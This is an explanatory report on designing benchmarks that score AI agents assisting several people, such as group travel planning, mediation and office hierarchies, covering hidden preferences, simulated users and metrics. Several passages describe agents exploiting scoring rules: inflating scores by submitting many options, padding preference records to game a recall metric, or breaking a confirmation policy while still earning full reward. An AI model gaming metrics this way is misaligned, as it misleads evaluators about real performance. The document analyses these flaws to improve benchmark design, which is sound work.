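# Designing benchmarks for AI agents that assist several people: scoring outcomes and dialogue with simulated users

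## What a multi-party assistance benchmark is made of

A multi-party assistance benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure how well different AI agents help several people at once. An agent is a program built on a large language model that can also use tools such as a flight search. Language models also play the people it helps. In one problem, three friends might ask the agent to plan a week on the Chinese island of Hainan. One refuses to visit a certain temple, another wants to see that temple above all else, and the third worries about money. None of them has mentioned any of this yet, so the agent has to find it out by asking, deal with the conflict and produce a plan.

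### One trip from start to finish

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most fully documented example. It covers 650 trips within China for groups of two to six people, and it has the parts that most such benchmarks share: tasks, hidden preferences, simulated users, conversation rules, tools and scorers.

The *agent* is always the system under test. A *simulated user* is a language model instructed to play one person with given preferences and rules of behaviour. A *principal* is a person whose own interests the agent should serve. In group travel, nearly everyone on the trip is a principal, but small children are included without preferences of their own. An *episode* is one complete run of a task, from the opening messages to the final result.

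Cheng and colleagues print one traveller's preferences in full. He is the boyfriend in a party of three going to Haikou, Sanya and Wanning for seven days. The task description includes little more than the cities, the dates, the departure city and the kind of group. The designers also give him a far more detailed set of *original preferences*, which they fix in advance and the agent never sees. He will spend at most 6,800 yuan. He insists on flying and would rather not take a train. He wants no more than four sights and nine active hours a day, and would rather avoid luxury hotels. In Sanya he must see a sailing port and refuses to visit Nanshan Temple. Every like or dislike has a strength: must, prefer, avoid or reject. The paper doesn't give his companions' preferences, so suppose that Nanshan Temple is a must for his girlfriend.

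The episode opens with one message from each traveller, and each message gives away only one to three preferences. After that, the simulated users reveal more only when the agent asks or somebody proposes something they strongly object to. Most of the agent's early work is therefore *elicitation*, getting people to state preferences they have not volunteered. Everyone talks in one group chat. When the agent tags a user by name, that user speaks next; otherwise users take turns in order. A trip of this size counts as medium difficulty, which allows 20 rounds, and every four rounds the agent must review the preferences and conflicts it has found so far. Between messages it can call ten tools, for example to look up opening hours, train times or the weather. The replies come from a store of about 250,000 saved real records, or from a language model imitating the tool when no record matches,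 so that agents tested months apart work under the same conditions.

Suppose the agent asks both of them about Sanya and learns that the temple is a must for her but the boyfriend rejects it. It can leave the temple out, take everybody anyway, split the group for an afternoon, or ask him to give way. Fulfilling a must earns 2 points, taking someone to a place they reject loses 2, and each split into two parties loses 1. The agent's instructions list these values. For this disagreement, leaving the temple out scores 0. Taking everybody also scores 0, because the 2 points for her must cancel the 2 lost for him. Splitting the group scores 1. Asking him to give way scores 2 if he agrees, because the temple then no longer counts as a place he rejects.

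The designers decide beforehand which simulated users are willing to compromise, and no user will agree to more than two compromises in an episode. Because a user's wishes can change during the episode, the software separately records what the user originally wanted, what the agent believes the user wants, and what the user wants after any compromise.

The episode ends as soon as the agent outputs a complete plan in the required format. The travellers can't ask for changes, as they could when planning a real holiday, and Cheng and colleagues list this as a limitation. The plan and the conversation are then scored separately. An *outcome score* is computed from the final result. Here it measures how well the plan suits the travellers, how evenly it suits them, and whether it is feasible. A *process score* is computed from the conversation that led to the plan. Cheng and colleagues use an *LLM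 judge* for this, a language model that grades the transcript against a written rubric.

### Three settings that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "multi-user" for tests that differ widely in whom the agent serves. In the Hainan example, one agent serves several principals, each with a stake in the outcome, and a choice that pleases one can disappoint another.

PeopleJoin, by contrast, has one principal. Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme (2025), in *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering*, built it around fictitious organisations of 2 to 20 people. One employee asks a question, and the agent has to collect the answer from colleagues who each hold some of the documents. In one illustration, Alice wants the names and budgets of some departments. She has half of the relevant table and Dante has the other half. The staff directory points to Chen, who doesn't have the data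 but knows that Dante does. The colleagues supply information but have no stake in what Alice gets, so no answer can be unfair to them.

Jhamtani et al. grade the answer as wrong, partly right or right (0, 50 or 100). Because the colleagues' time is limited, the benchmark also counts the messages, the words and the people contacted, and checks whether those were the people the agent needed. Finding the right person is part of the difficulty. An agent that sent Alice's question once to everybody averaged 34.6 on answers, against 54.8 for one that chose whom to ask and followed up. However, an agent can do well on all these measures without ever having to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

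In the remaining setting, the agent mediates between disputing parties. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) adapts six cases from Harvard Law School's negotiation teaching materials. In one, a drug company and a health insurer are deadlocked over a contract. The parties argue with each other, and the agent decides when to step in and what to say. *ProMediate* measures how far the parties agree on each topic as the conversation goes on.

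Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea in *SoCRATES* to 40 scenarios based on real conflicts in eight domains, from healthcare to international disputes. They kept a scenario only if three trial runs without a mediator all ended in deadlock. The mediator sees the background, the topics and the dialogue, but not the parties' starting positions or priorities. The main score compares each run with a *matched control*, a rerun of the same task with one feature changed (here, the mediator is removed). If the parties reach an agreement level of 0.40 on their own and 0.55 with the mediator, the mediator has closed a quarter of the 0.60 gap to full agreement and scores 25.

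Agreement is not the same as benefit, though. A party that gives up nearly everything may raise the agreement score, but the loss would lower a group-travel score, which adds up what each person got. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) measures satisfaction separately for a related reason: all parties can accept a settlement and still feel badly served by it. A designer who wants to know whether an agent serves a group well can use the mediators' methods for tracking a conversation, but should be careful about adopting their definition of success.

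### The Muses-Bench formulation

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, draw the line between principals and mere information sources explicitly, and write down the several-principals case as an optimisation problem. Their benchmark is called Muses-Bench. The problem is:

$$\text{maximise} \quad w_1 U_1(a; C_1, p_1) + \dots + w_N U_N(a; C_N, p_N)$$

$$\text{over the actions } a \text{ in } \mathcal{A} \text{ that also belong to } \mathcal{F}(C^{\text{share}}, \Pi)$$

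The symbols mean the following.

- $a$ is an action by the agent, such as a reply, a tool call or a decision to disclose something. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all actions it could take.
- $N$ is the number of users. Each has a number from 1 to $N$, and $i$ below stands for any one of these.
- $U_i$ is the utility of user $i$: a number for how good the action is for that person. It covers whether their task succeeds, whether their private information stays private and whether the result fits their preferences.
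- $C_i$ is what only user $i$ knows or has, for example a personal calendar, until they share it.
- $p_i$ is the user's authority: their role and how much say it gives them.
- $w_i$ is the weight on user $i$'s utility. It is zero or more, and comes from outside the conversation.
- $C^{\text{share}}$ is the information that the access rules let the agent see in common.
- $\Pi$ is the policy, the explicit rules on authority and access.
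- $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions that the policy permits, given the shared information.

In words: among the permitted actions, pick the one with the largest weighted total of benefits.

The policy contains two kinds of hard rule. The agent may not satisfy a lower-ranking request at the expense of a conflicting higher-ranking one, and it may not reveal private information to anyone whom the policy does not authorise. Weights alone could not guarantee the first rule. Suppose a chief executive with weight 9 disagrees with five junior engineers with weight 2 each, and each person gains one unit of utility from getting their way. The engineers' total of 10 would exceed the chief executive's 9. The rule excludes the engineers' preferred action from $\mathcal{F}$, however many of them ask for it.

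Yang and colleagues fix the weights by rule rather than having the agent ask users for them or learn them from data. The benchmark has three scenarios, and each fills in the formula differently. In the first, users give conflicting instructions, and the users' ranks determine whose instruction takes priority. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to new model development while an engineer asks to carry on. In the second, the agent guards confidential information such as a salary database, and what matters is whether the person is on the authorised list, regardless of rank. In the third, the agent schedules a meeting. All weights are equal, and the time has to work for every required participant.

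An agent can do well on Muses-Bench without judging how much one person's wish should count against another's, because the benchmark fixes the hierarchy. Yang and colleagues say they test compliance with explicit policies. They leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work and call the fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation." The simplification is sensible because the right answer is usually checkable when the weights are known. If the weights were contested, designers would first have to settle a question of fairness on which reasonable people disagree.

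The formula also fits group travel, with some adjustment. The main utility measure in GroupTravelBench gives every traveller equal weight, adds up their points, subtracts penalties for splitting up the group and divides by the number of travellers. Any such sum ignores how the points are distributed, so a plan worth 10, 10 and 1 to three friends has the same total as a plan worth 7 to each. GroupTravelBench therefore also reports the lowest traveller's score as a percentage of the highest, which is 10 for the first plan and 100 for the second.

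### Where the design came from

The idea of scoring an assistant's conversation with several people by the decision they reach is a few years old. *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) describes three cooperative tasks. In one, an assistant helps people in different cities book flights that arrive at about the same time. The paper calls this task Mediation, although the travellers have no quarrel. In this report's terms, they are principals sharing an agent. The environment could in principle take any number of users, but the version built had two.

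The assistant chatted with each traveller separately. It could see both travellers' flight options and work calendars, but not their personal calendars or which meetings mattered to them. A pair of flights scored better if it was cheap, clashed with few important commitments and had arrival times close together. Lin and colleagues rescaled the total so that the worst possible pair got 0 and the best got 1. Their general formula also subtracts a penalty for every message, since talking takes people's time. They leave this penalty out of the final reward in the flight task and report dialogue length next to the score instead.

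People also played the assistant, and in the flight task human pairs got close to the maximum score. GPT-3, then the current language model, had trouble assisting two people. It sometimes asked one traveller about their preferences and then made a proposal without consulting the other.

The next influential benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), returned to a single user and used much stricter scoring. The agent acts as a customer service representative in 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer from a written instruction that the agent cannot see. The agent talks to the customer, consults the company's policy and changes records in a database. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed. The reward is 1 if both checks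 pass and 0 otherwise. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The only correct change to the database is the return, and the messages must include the amounts "54.04" and "41.64".

This works because Yao and colleagues wrote every instruction so that only one final state could be right. They ran trial conversations and reworded the instructions until they found no ambiguity left. The approach proved popular, and a successor, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training tool-using agents. The approach is harder to apply to friends planning a holiday, because a group that wants incompatible things often has many defensible plans, some better than others, and a single correct database can't represent that. Group benchmarks with real conflicts of preference have mostly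 gone back to graded scores of the kind Lin and colleagues used.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also had one simulated user, a traveller who hinted at preferences without stating them. For example, a traveller who wanted a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule. The agent had to choose among prepared options for flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. The best option scored 1, any other acceptable option 0.8, and anything else 0. The benchmark separately counted how many of the traveller's preferences came out in the conversation, which was new for this line of work. Because the traveller volunteered a preference when the conversation had made no progress for a while, the benchmark counted preferences the agent drew out by asking as active and volunteered ones as passive.

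### Why the result and the conversation both get a score

One reason to score the conversation as well as the result is that the result doesn't show some of what people care about. Yao and colleagues point out that in their own benchmark, an agent that issues a return without first getting the customer's confirmation breaks the company's policy but still gets full reward, because the database ends up correct. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses the same kind of final check for simplicity, while noting that it overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. With a group, such a check overlooks more, since the agent might have pestered one person with questions or settled every conflict by pressing whoever gives in most easily. A weaker reason is that an agent can produce a good plan by guessing. Many visitors to Sanya like beaches, so a plan full of beaches may suit three friends whom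 nobody consulted, but this sort of luck tends to even out over hundreds of tasks.

A scoring rule can also let an agent score well without learning what the user wants. In one version of UserBench, the agent could submit several options for each part of the trip, and only the best one counted. GPT-4o had the highest score in that version, 0.71, although it uncovered only 15% of the traveller's preferences. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered 42% and scored 0.61. When each agent could submit just one option, GPT-4o's score fell to 0.33. Its earlier score came largely from covering several possibilities at once, which is of little use to a traveller who needs one recommendation.

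The reverse happens when an agent learns what people want but can't turn it into a good plan. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-3 dialogues between two humans with only the final proposal removed, and having it make that proposal. Its proposals for a city outing were well short of the human ones, and it failed at matching reviewers to papers. A designer who saw only the final scores might conclude that the agent asks bad questions, and try to improve those instead of its planning.

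GroupTravelBench shows both patterns. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Max each captured 31% of the travellers' preferences. GPT-5.1 then scored 85 out of 100 with the LLM judge but only 7.2 points of utility per traveller, while Qwen3.6-Max scored 57 with the judge and 9.7 points of utility. Besides conversation, the judge scores cover invented facts, tool use and how considerate the finished plan is. But on the two grades that concern the dialogue most directly, interaction and conflict handling, GPT-5.1 nearly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose plans were worth 10.5 points per traveller.

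## Writing the tasks and the hidden preferences

Designers write each simulated user's preferences as entries in a fixed form so that a program can compare the finished plan with what each person wanted. Without that comparison, a figure such as 10.5 points per traveller would be meaningless. If the designers had written only that the girlfriend likes places with atmosphere, a program couldn't check whether a plan for Sanya suited her. The fixed form also limits what the simulated users can want and disagree about.

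### Preferences that a program can score

Cheng and colleagues give each traveller in GroupTravelBench a table of preferences. Some fields cover the whole trip, while others cover attractions and food in each city. Preferences marked must or reject are strong and count for 2 points, while those marked prefer or avoid are weak and count for 1. Limits on money and pace are also strong.

| Applies to | Field | Strong entries (2 points) | Weak entries (1 point) |
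|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trip | Budget | The most this person will spend | None |
| Whole trip | Transport | Modes they insist on or refuse | Modes they would like or would rather avoid |
| Whole trip | Pace | The most sights and the most active hours per day | None |
| Whole trip | Hotels | None | Classes they like or would rather avoid |
| Each city | Attractions | Named places they must see or refuse to visit | Categories they like or dislike, such as museums |
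| Each city | Food | Named dishes or restaurants they must try or refuse | Kinds of food they like or would rather avoid |

For attractions, strong entries are always names and weak entries are always categories. Cheng and colleagues argue that people talk this way, naming a sight they are set on but expressing casual tastes as "museums" or "theme parks". Names are also easy to score, because a program only has to look for them in the plan. But some ordinary wishes don't fit this format. For example, a traveller can't refuse all temples, only named ones such as Nanshan Temple, because a dislike of a whole category is always weak.

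A plan gains points for fulfilling a must or a prefer and loses points for going against a reject or an avoid. Leaving a like unfulfilled or respecting a dislike doesn't change the score. The plan also loses points if it exceeds a budget or pace limit, but gains none for staying within it. In Wanning, for example, the boyfriend from the Hainan trip must see a coffee-themed attraction, likes natural scenery and dislikes temples. A plan with the coffee attraction, some natural scenery and a temple (other than the one he refuses by name) gives him 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 points for attractions. A plan with no attractions there gives him 0.

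Cheng and colleagues justify the rule by saying that a fulfilled wish is a bonus, whereas a broken taboo is a failure. The rule also stops an agent from collecting points for doing nothing, which would happen if every place a traveller refused to visit earned credit for staying off the plan. But a traveller who misses the one sight they came for gets the same 0 for attractions as a traveller who didn't care where the group went.

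### From real places to finished tasks

Real group chats about holidays are private and full of hints, so Cheng and colleagues generate their tasks instead, in four stages: collecting data, outlining a trip, writing the preferences and checking them.

Most of the data are real, including about 338,000 attractions, restaurants and hotels from Chinese map services, and train and flight prices between cities. The data also include 3,718 anonymised user profiles, with details such as age, gender, marital status and whether the person has children. The researchers themselves defined the 22 group types, which range from a couple to six college roommates. Each type comes with a paragraph on how such a group usually decides, what it tends to argue about and who is most likely to give way.

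To outline a trip, a program randomly picks a group type, one to three neighbouring cities, a departure city and a length of two to seven days. It also picks which travellers will be willing to compromise, from a list of combinations plausible for that type of group. Popular destinations come up more often. Shanghai, for example, has three times the weight of a minor tourist city.

The program then matches each role to a profile, so a grandfather gets one with a suitable age and family situation. The language model Gemini-3-Flash writes the table of preferences. Its prompt contains the profile, each city's 100 most popular attractions, the available categories of food and hotel, and real fares. The model may choose only from these lists. It must give each person at least one dislike and a budget that covers the cheapest return fare plus basic food and lodging.

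If the model wrote every table independently, a married couple would have no more in common than two strangers. They might turn up with different budgets, one insisting on the train and the other on flying. If the program copied one table to everybody, the agent could question one traveller and ignore the rest, and nobody would ever disagree. Cheng and colleagues therefore copy part of the table, and the part depends on how close the two people are:

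- **Partners and close companions** share all the trip-wide fields and the categories they like or dislike. The model rewrites only the named places and dishes.
- **Friends with a similar travel style** share only the trip-wide fields, and the model rewrites everything about the cities.
- **Independent travellers** get an entirely new table. The first person in every group is one of these, and looser groups such as roommates contain more of them.

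The reasoning is that close-knit groups almost never clash over whether to fly or what class of hotel to book, but often disagree about which museum to visit. This is plausible for hotels but less so for money, which plenty of couples argue about. The design also lets an agent that has learned one partner's budget safely assume the other's, and the benchmark won't penalise it for failing to ask.

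In the last stage, a program checks that every must-see sight and must-eat item exists in the map data. If any are missing, it has the model try again up to three times. If the same place appears under two contradictory strengths, the program keeps the stronger one. It also checks that the transport each traveller insists on or prefers runs on the route. If it doesn't, the program keeps the preference but marks the traveller as willing to compromise.

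Of the 650 finished tasks, 200 are easy, 250 medium and 200 hard. Together they contain 2,748 travellers with preferences, an average of 4.2 per task, and each has about 23 preferences. An agent would therefore have to discover about 140 preferences in 25 rounds of conversation to learn all those of a group of six.

### How much the travellers disagree

Cheng and colleagues count a conflict whenever one traveller likes or insists on an item that another dislikes or refuses. For sights and food, both preferences must concern the same city. If one person wants to see Nanshan Temple and two others refuse, that makes two conflicts. At least one conflict occurs in 77.4% of tasks. The median is 4 per task, but a few tasks have far more (up to 54), which raises the mean to 7.52.

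Food is the most common source of conflict, appearing in 56.2% of tasks, followed by categories of attraction (43.4%), named attractions (33.1%), transport (25.4%) and hotels (23.2%). Only five tasks have one traveller insisting on a mode of transport that another refuses. The designers kept these rare because the group has to travel between cities together and can't resolve the conflict by splitting up.

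The count leaves out some disagreements that would matter on a real trip. It doesn't compare budgets, so a traveller with 3,000 yuan and one with 10,000 are not counted as being in conflict. It doesn't compare names with categories, so it misses the conflict when one person must see a particular temple and another dislikes temples. It also leaves out competition for time. Travellers have on average 2.8 must-see attractions per city, so a group of six could name up to 17 places in a city where they spend two days. The agent would then have to leave out places that somebody must see, even though nobody objects to any of them.

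The designers control the amount of conflict indirectly. Copying more of the table between travellers reduces conflict, and requiring at least one dislike per person raises it. The designers also prompt the model to favour popular attractions for both likes and dislikes, which probably raises conflict further because two people are then more likely to name the same place.

Difficulty comes from a separate formula:

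$$s = 0.5\,f_N + 0.3\,f_D + 0.2\,f_C$$

Here $f_N$, $f_D$ and $f_C$ are ratings from 1 to 5 for the number of people, days and cities. A task is easy if $s$ is at most 2.8, hard if it is at least 4.2, and medium in between. For example, ratings of 5 for people, 4 for days and 3 for cities give $s$ = 2.5 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 4.3, so the task is hard.

The formula doesn't include conflicts, but their mean number per task still rises with difficulty, from 1.82 in the easy set to 6.52 in the medium set and 14.46 in the hard set. Much of this increase comes from having more travellers and cities. Two travellers can clash in two ways, since either can want what the other refuses. Six travellers have 30 such combinations, and every extra city adds more places to disagree about. Dividing the mean number of conflicts by the average number of combinations and the average number of cities gives roughly 0.2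 at all three levels. This calculation is crude, because clashes over hotels and transport don't depend on the number of cities, but it suggests that two travellers disagree about as often per city in hard tasks as in easy ones.

The difficulty labels can therefore mislead. No group of fewer than five people counts as hard, however much its members disagree, while four of the 200 hard tasks and about half of the easy ones contain no counted conflict. If an agent does worse on the hard set, the cause could be the disagreements, the longer itinerary or the number of people to question. To isolate the effect of conflict, a designer should compare groups of the same size, on trips of the same length, with different amounts of conflict.

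### Teaching cases, real disputes and invented offices

Designers can also take conflicts from existing teaching exercises. The six Harvard exercises that Liu and colleagues adapted for ProMediate normally take students two to three hours. Each has three to six parties and three to five topics, with a short list of options for each topic. In one case, a hospital has paid to settle two lawsuits over prescriptions, and a committee must decide when doctors have to consult a colleague. The options range from never requiring consultation to always requiring it when the drug is borderline or outside the doctor's specialty. One participant would prefer to leave things as they are, ranks voluntary consultation second, and considers the strictest option unacceptable.

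A ranking like this is easy to write and easy for a language model to act on. But it gives only the order of the options, not how much worse each one is than the one above it. A program can't determine from it whether this participant would lose more by accepting voluntary consultation or a second choice on staffing, so it can't add up what a whole settlement is worth to them.

For SoCRATES, Yun and colleagues have a language model with web access find a well-documented public dispute in a given field and write a report on it. Another model, GPT-5.4, turns the report into a scenario with fictional names, at most four topics and a few concrete options for each. One report covered the long fight over closing Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a hospital in New York. The scenario renames the hospital Downtown General. Its owner loses $120–150 million a year on it and needs a regulator's approval to close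 it. The scenario reflects the topics of the real dispute well, covering emergency care, money for neighbouring hospitals, jobs, and accountability for cutting services too early. However, the basic version includes only the owner and the regulator, leaving out the unions, residents and neighbouring hospitals that were also involved.

GPT-5.4 also divides 100 points among the topics for each party, and its instructions forbid spreading them evenly. The points show which topics matter most to each party, which is part of what a ranking lacks. But a party's position on each topic is still a sentence or two of prose, so a program can't calculate the value of a complete deal here either.

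For Muses-Bench, Yang and colleagues generated office staff from a template that combines one of eight jobs, such as software engineer or HR specialist, with an age, a temperament, a working style, a length of service and an attitude to security. Authority depends on rank: 9 or 10 for top executives, 8 for vice-presidents, 6 for managers, 4 for senior staff, 2 for junior staff and 1 for interns. The preferences are simple. In the meeting scenarios, for example, each time either suits a person or doesn't, and people prefer some suitable times to others. This makes it easy to produce many tasks, and the benchmark has 1,602 scenarios with instructions from several users, 216 on confidential information and 216 on meetings.

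With such a tidy hierarchy, an agent can guess the right answer from job titles without reading the stated authority levels. Yang and colleagues tested this by showing titles next to the levels and giving the highest authority to the most junior title. The prompt explained that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 63.6% of the instructions correctly in this version, compared with 70.3% when titles and levels agreed. The scores of three other models hardly changed. Designers can easily mix up such cues from the start.

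### Where the tasks can go wrong

An impossible task is easy to overlook because its scores look like those of a hard task. The checks in GroupTravelBench examine preferences piece by piece, without building a complete trip. They don't test the budget either, which is only right if the model followed its instructions. Graded scoring reduces the problem, since it can still rank plans when none satisfies everybody. But the benchmark also has a pass-or-fail test of whether a plan is physically feasible, and no agent passed it in more than 12% of runs. Impossible tasks probably aren't the main reason for the low pass rates, because Cheng and colleagues found that the most common error by far was leaving out the local transport between two places, which an agent could have added.

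The problem is more serious in SoCRATES, which keeps only scenarios that end in deadlock without a mediator. These include disputes that a good mediator could help with, but also disputes in which no deal would be acceptable to both sides. The best mediator Yun and colleagues tested closed about a third of the gap to full agreement on average, and it's unclear how much of the rest anyone could have closed. Meetings are much easier to check because a program can try every time slot. Yang and colleagues calculate the best result attainable in each meeting scenario and report the agent's result as a share of it. Where this is impractical, as with week-long trips, a designer can still construct one acceptable solution per task and run it through the scorer.

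Relying on a single model to write the preferences is another weakness. GroupTravelBench uses real people's profiles, but Gemini-3-Flash makes up specific preferences to fit them, such as a grandfather's refusal to visit a particular temple. If the model usually gives grandfathers a liking for gardens, an agent with the same stereotype will do well without asking what they like. The same model also serves as the LLM judge, whose criteria include how well a plan accommodates older travellers. Its stereotypes could therefore affect both the travellers' preferences and the scores for how considerately a plan treats them.

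Random draws, as in Muses-Bench, avoid one model's biases but can produce odd people, such as a 22-year-old director with ten years' service. Yang and colleagues had people rate 60 of the access and meeting scenarios for plausibility, and the average was 4.18 out of 5. This suggests the situations are plausible, but a plausible preference can still be uncommon. To check whether the mix of preferences is realistic, designers would need to ask real groups to fill in the same form and compare the results.

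Each benchmark also reflects a particular place. Cheng and colleagues warn that results from their trips in China may not carry over to other countries. Adapting their benchmark would take more than new maps and fares, because its group types and its assumptions about who shares a budget also reflect particular habits of family travel. SoCRATES takes its eight fields of conflict from Harvard's teaching materials. Yun and colleagues made its simulated parties speak English even when their profiles describe them as Korean or Chinese, to separate the effect of culture from that of language.

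Simulated parties, like people in real negotiations, don't stick to the options on a list. Liu and colleagues first tried to track each party's preferences among the listed options during the conversation, but the parties kept proposing new or intermediate options, and the measure showed no clear trend. The researchers then had a language model describe each party's position in free text. This method can handle new proposals, but it depends on the model reading them correctly.

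GroupTravelBench keeps the fixed form and limits its simulated users to it. A traveller who agrees to compromise can remove an entry or change its value, for example by raising a budget from 1,500 to 1,800 yuan. But if the boyfriend offered to visit Nanshan Temple only if the group left within an hour, the table would have no field for that condition. Designers can look for such offers in trial conversations with real people and add a field for any that recur.

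## Keeping original preferences, the agent's beliefs and accepted compromises apart

One table of preferences per traveller is not enough once somebody compromises. Suppose the boyfriend on the Hainan trip first refuses to visit Nanshan Temple, then agrees. If the software leaves his refusal in the table, a plan that includes the temple loses points for a visit he accepted. If it deletes the refusal, there is no record that he gave anything up. Either way, the table doesn't show whether the agent understood his answer.

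### Three records for each traveller

Cheng and colleagues therefore keep three tables for every traveller in GroupTravelBench, all with the same fields. An *accepted compromise* is a preference change that the traveller agreed to during the conversation.

| Record | What it contains | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original preferences, $p_i$ | What traveller $i$ wants at the start | The designers, before the episode | The simulated user playing $i$, and the software that sets up the effective table |
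| Inferred preferences, $\hat{p}_i$ | What the agent believes $i$ wants | The agent | The agent and the scorer |
| Effective preferences, $p_i^{\text{eff}}$ | The original preferences after all accepted compromises | The software | The scorer |

The agent sees neither the original nor the effective preferences. If it could read the effective table, it wouldn't need to understand what people tell it. If it could also write to that table, it could mark any disagreement as settled without resolving it.

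### How a compromise enters the record

The effective table changes only through a fixed procedure:

1. The agent notices a conflict, tags one traveller by name and asks whether he would accept a specific change. Its instructions forbid it to use the names of table fields, so it has to ask about the temple in ordinary words.
2. If the traveller is willing to compromise, he agrees in a sentence and adds a hidden marker on a new line. The marker names the field (here, the attractions he refuses to visit in Sanya) and gives its complete new value, an empty list.
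3. The software checks that the previous message came from the agent and tagged this traveller, and that the field exists. If a check fails, the simulated user has to write a new reply, with up to three retries.
4. If the checks succeed, the software overwrites the field in the effective table and cuts the marker out of the message.
5. The agent and the other travellers see only the sentence, perhaps "All right, I'll come along." The agent has to recognise this as a compromise and update its own table.

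These checks cover the marker's form but not its meaning. Suppose the boyfriend refused two temples in Sanya and later accepted one. The marker replaces the whole list, so it must repeat the temple he still refuses. If the language model playing him leaves it out, the software deletes both refusals. The model could also agree in the dialogue but omit the marker. The effective table would then keep the refusal, and an agent that understood him correctly would lose points for taking him to the temple he had accepted.

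A designer can prevent the first error with a program that rejects any marker affecting entries the agent didn't ask about. Catching a forgotten marker is harder, because something has to read the reply and decide whether it expresses agreement. Updating the preferences in the simulated user's instructions also helps, because otherwise he may repeat his old refusal the next time the agent asks about Sanya.

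### A worked example

Three friends are planning a day out. To keep the example small, any item can have any strength, which GroupTravelBench's form wouldn't allow.

| Person | Original preferences | Effective preferences | The agent's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Must: museum. Prefer: hotpot | Unchanged | Must: museum. Prefer: hotpot |
| B | Reject: museum. Must: hike. Prefer: noodles | Must: hike. Prefer: noodles | Reject: museum. Must: hike |
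| C | Prefer: museum. Reject: hotpot | Unchanged | Prefer: museum |

The agent missed that B has agreed to drop the refusal of the museum, and it has not recorded B's taste for noodles or C's refusal of hotpot. A designer can compare the agent's five entries with the other tables in three ways. *Recall* is the share of the true preferences that the agent has recorded, and *precision* is the share of the agent's entries that are true.

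- **Recall against the effective preferences** is 4 out of 6, or 66.7%. It measures how much the agent knows of what people want now, which is the information it needs for planning.
- **Recall against the original preferences** is 5 out of 7, or 71.4%. It measures how much the agent found out about what people wanted at the start. B's refusal counts as a success here, because B did hold it.
- **Precision against the effective preferences** is 4 out of 5, or 80%. It measures how far the planner can trust the record. The outdated refusal is the one false entry.

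Because the agent still believes that B refuses the museum, it may split the group even though all three would now accept the visit. Because it doesn't know about C's refusal, it may book a hotpot restaurant to please A. The outdated refusal lowers precision, and the missing one lowers recall.

Recall against the original preferences can fall when the agent correctly updates its record. If the agent had understood B and deleted the refusal, recall would have fallen to 4 out of 7, or 57.1%. A designer who wants to measure elicitation should therefore count an original preference as found if it appeared in the agent's record at any time.

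### What Preference Completeness leaves out

GroupTravelBench reports only recall against the effective preferences, under the name *Preference Completeness*:

$$\text{PC} = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_i \text{collected}_i}{\sum_i \text{possible}_i}$$

Here $\text{possible}_i$ is the number of entries in traveller $i$'s effective table, and $\text{collected}_i$ is the number of those the agent has recorded. Every matching item in a list counts. A single value, such as a budget, must match exactly.

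Cheng and colleagues say that keeping three tables lets them evaluate whether an agent tracks changes in preferences, but Preference Completeness can't show whether it tracks dropped ones. The agent in the example scores 66.7 whether or not it deletes B's outdated refusal, because the refusal is no longer among the possible entries. Deleting it would change only precision, from 80% to 100%.

Invented entries don't lower the score either. The example has four items (museum, hike, hotpot and noodles) and four strengths, so an agent that recorded every item at every strength for all three people would have 48 entries. Its Preference Completeness would be 100 and its precision 12.5%. Budgets are harder to guess this way, since the field holds only one value. The tested agents probably didn't do this, because their scores ranged from 18 to 64. But training an agent to maximise Preference Completeness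 would reward it for recording every possible preference. Reporting precision next to recall would remove the incentive.

In the published results, Preference Completeness measures almost only elicitation, because compromises were rare. DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained the most compromises, 0.65 per task, and across four representative agents an average of 67% of tasks had none. A task contains about 97 preferences, so a typical compromise affects around 1% of them, and scoring against the original table would have given nearly the same figures. No agent exceeded 31 on Preference Completeness except DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 64.0 overall, falling from 76 for pairs of travellers to 57 for groups of six.

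The formula also adds up the whole group's entries before dividing. In the example, the agent knows everything about A but only half of what B and C want. An agent that questioned one talkative friend and neglected another could still get a decent total, so it's worth also reporting the lowest individual recall.

### Lessons from dialogue state tracking

Researchers working on booking systems faced similar choices years earlier. In *dialogue state tracking*, a program reads a conversation with a customer and keeps a list of what the customer wants, such as a cheap restaurant in the city centre. The standard measure is *joint goal accuracy*, the share of turns at which the whole list is correct.

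This measure penalizes outdated and invented entries, but it is very strict. The agent's record in the museum example would score 0, the same as an empty one. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) points out that one early mistake can reduce the score of every later turn to zero, however well the program handles the rest of the conversation. In 642 of the 999 test conversations examined, the last turn scored zero, and the errors had mostly begun near the start.

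Researchers also tried scoring each field separately, but most fields are empty in any one conversation, so a program earns credit for every field it correctly leaves blank. *Granular Change Accuracy* (2024) gives an example in which two programs of very different quality get similar, inflated scores for this reason. The survey *Do you follow me?* (2022) describes another measure, average goal accuracy, which scores only the fields that are filled in the reference list. This removes the credit for blanks but, like Preference Completeness, does not penalize extra entries in other fields.

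Omissions are easier to diagnose in dialogue state tracking than in group benchmarks. The reference list in dialogue state tracking contains only what the customer has said so far, so any gap in the program's list is a failure to follow the conversation. In group benchmarks, travellers' hidden preferences include many that nobody has mentioned, so a low Preference Completeness score can mean that the agent didn't ask or that it didn't take in the answer.

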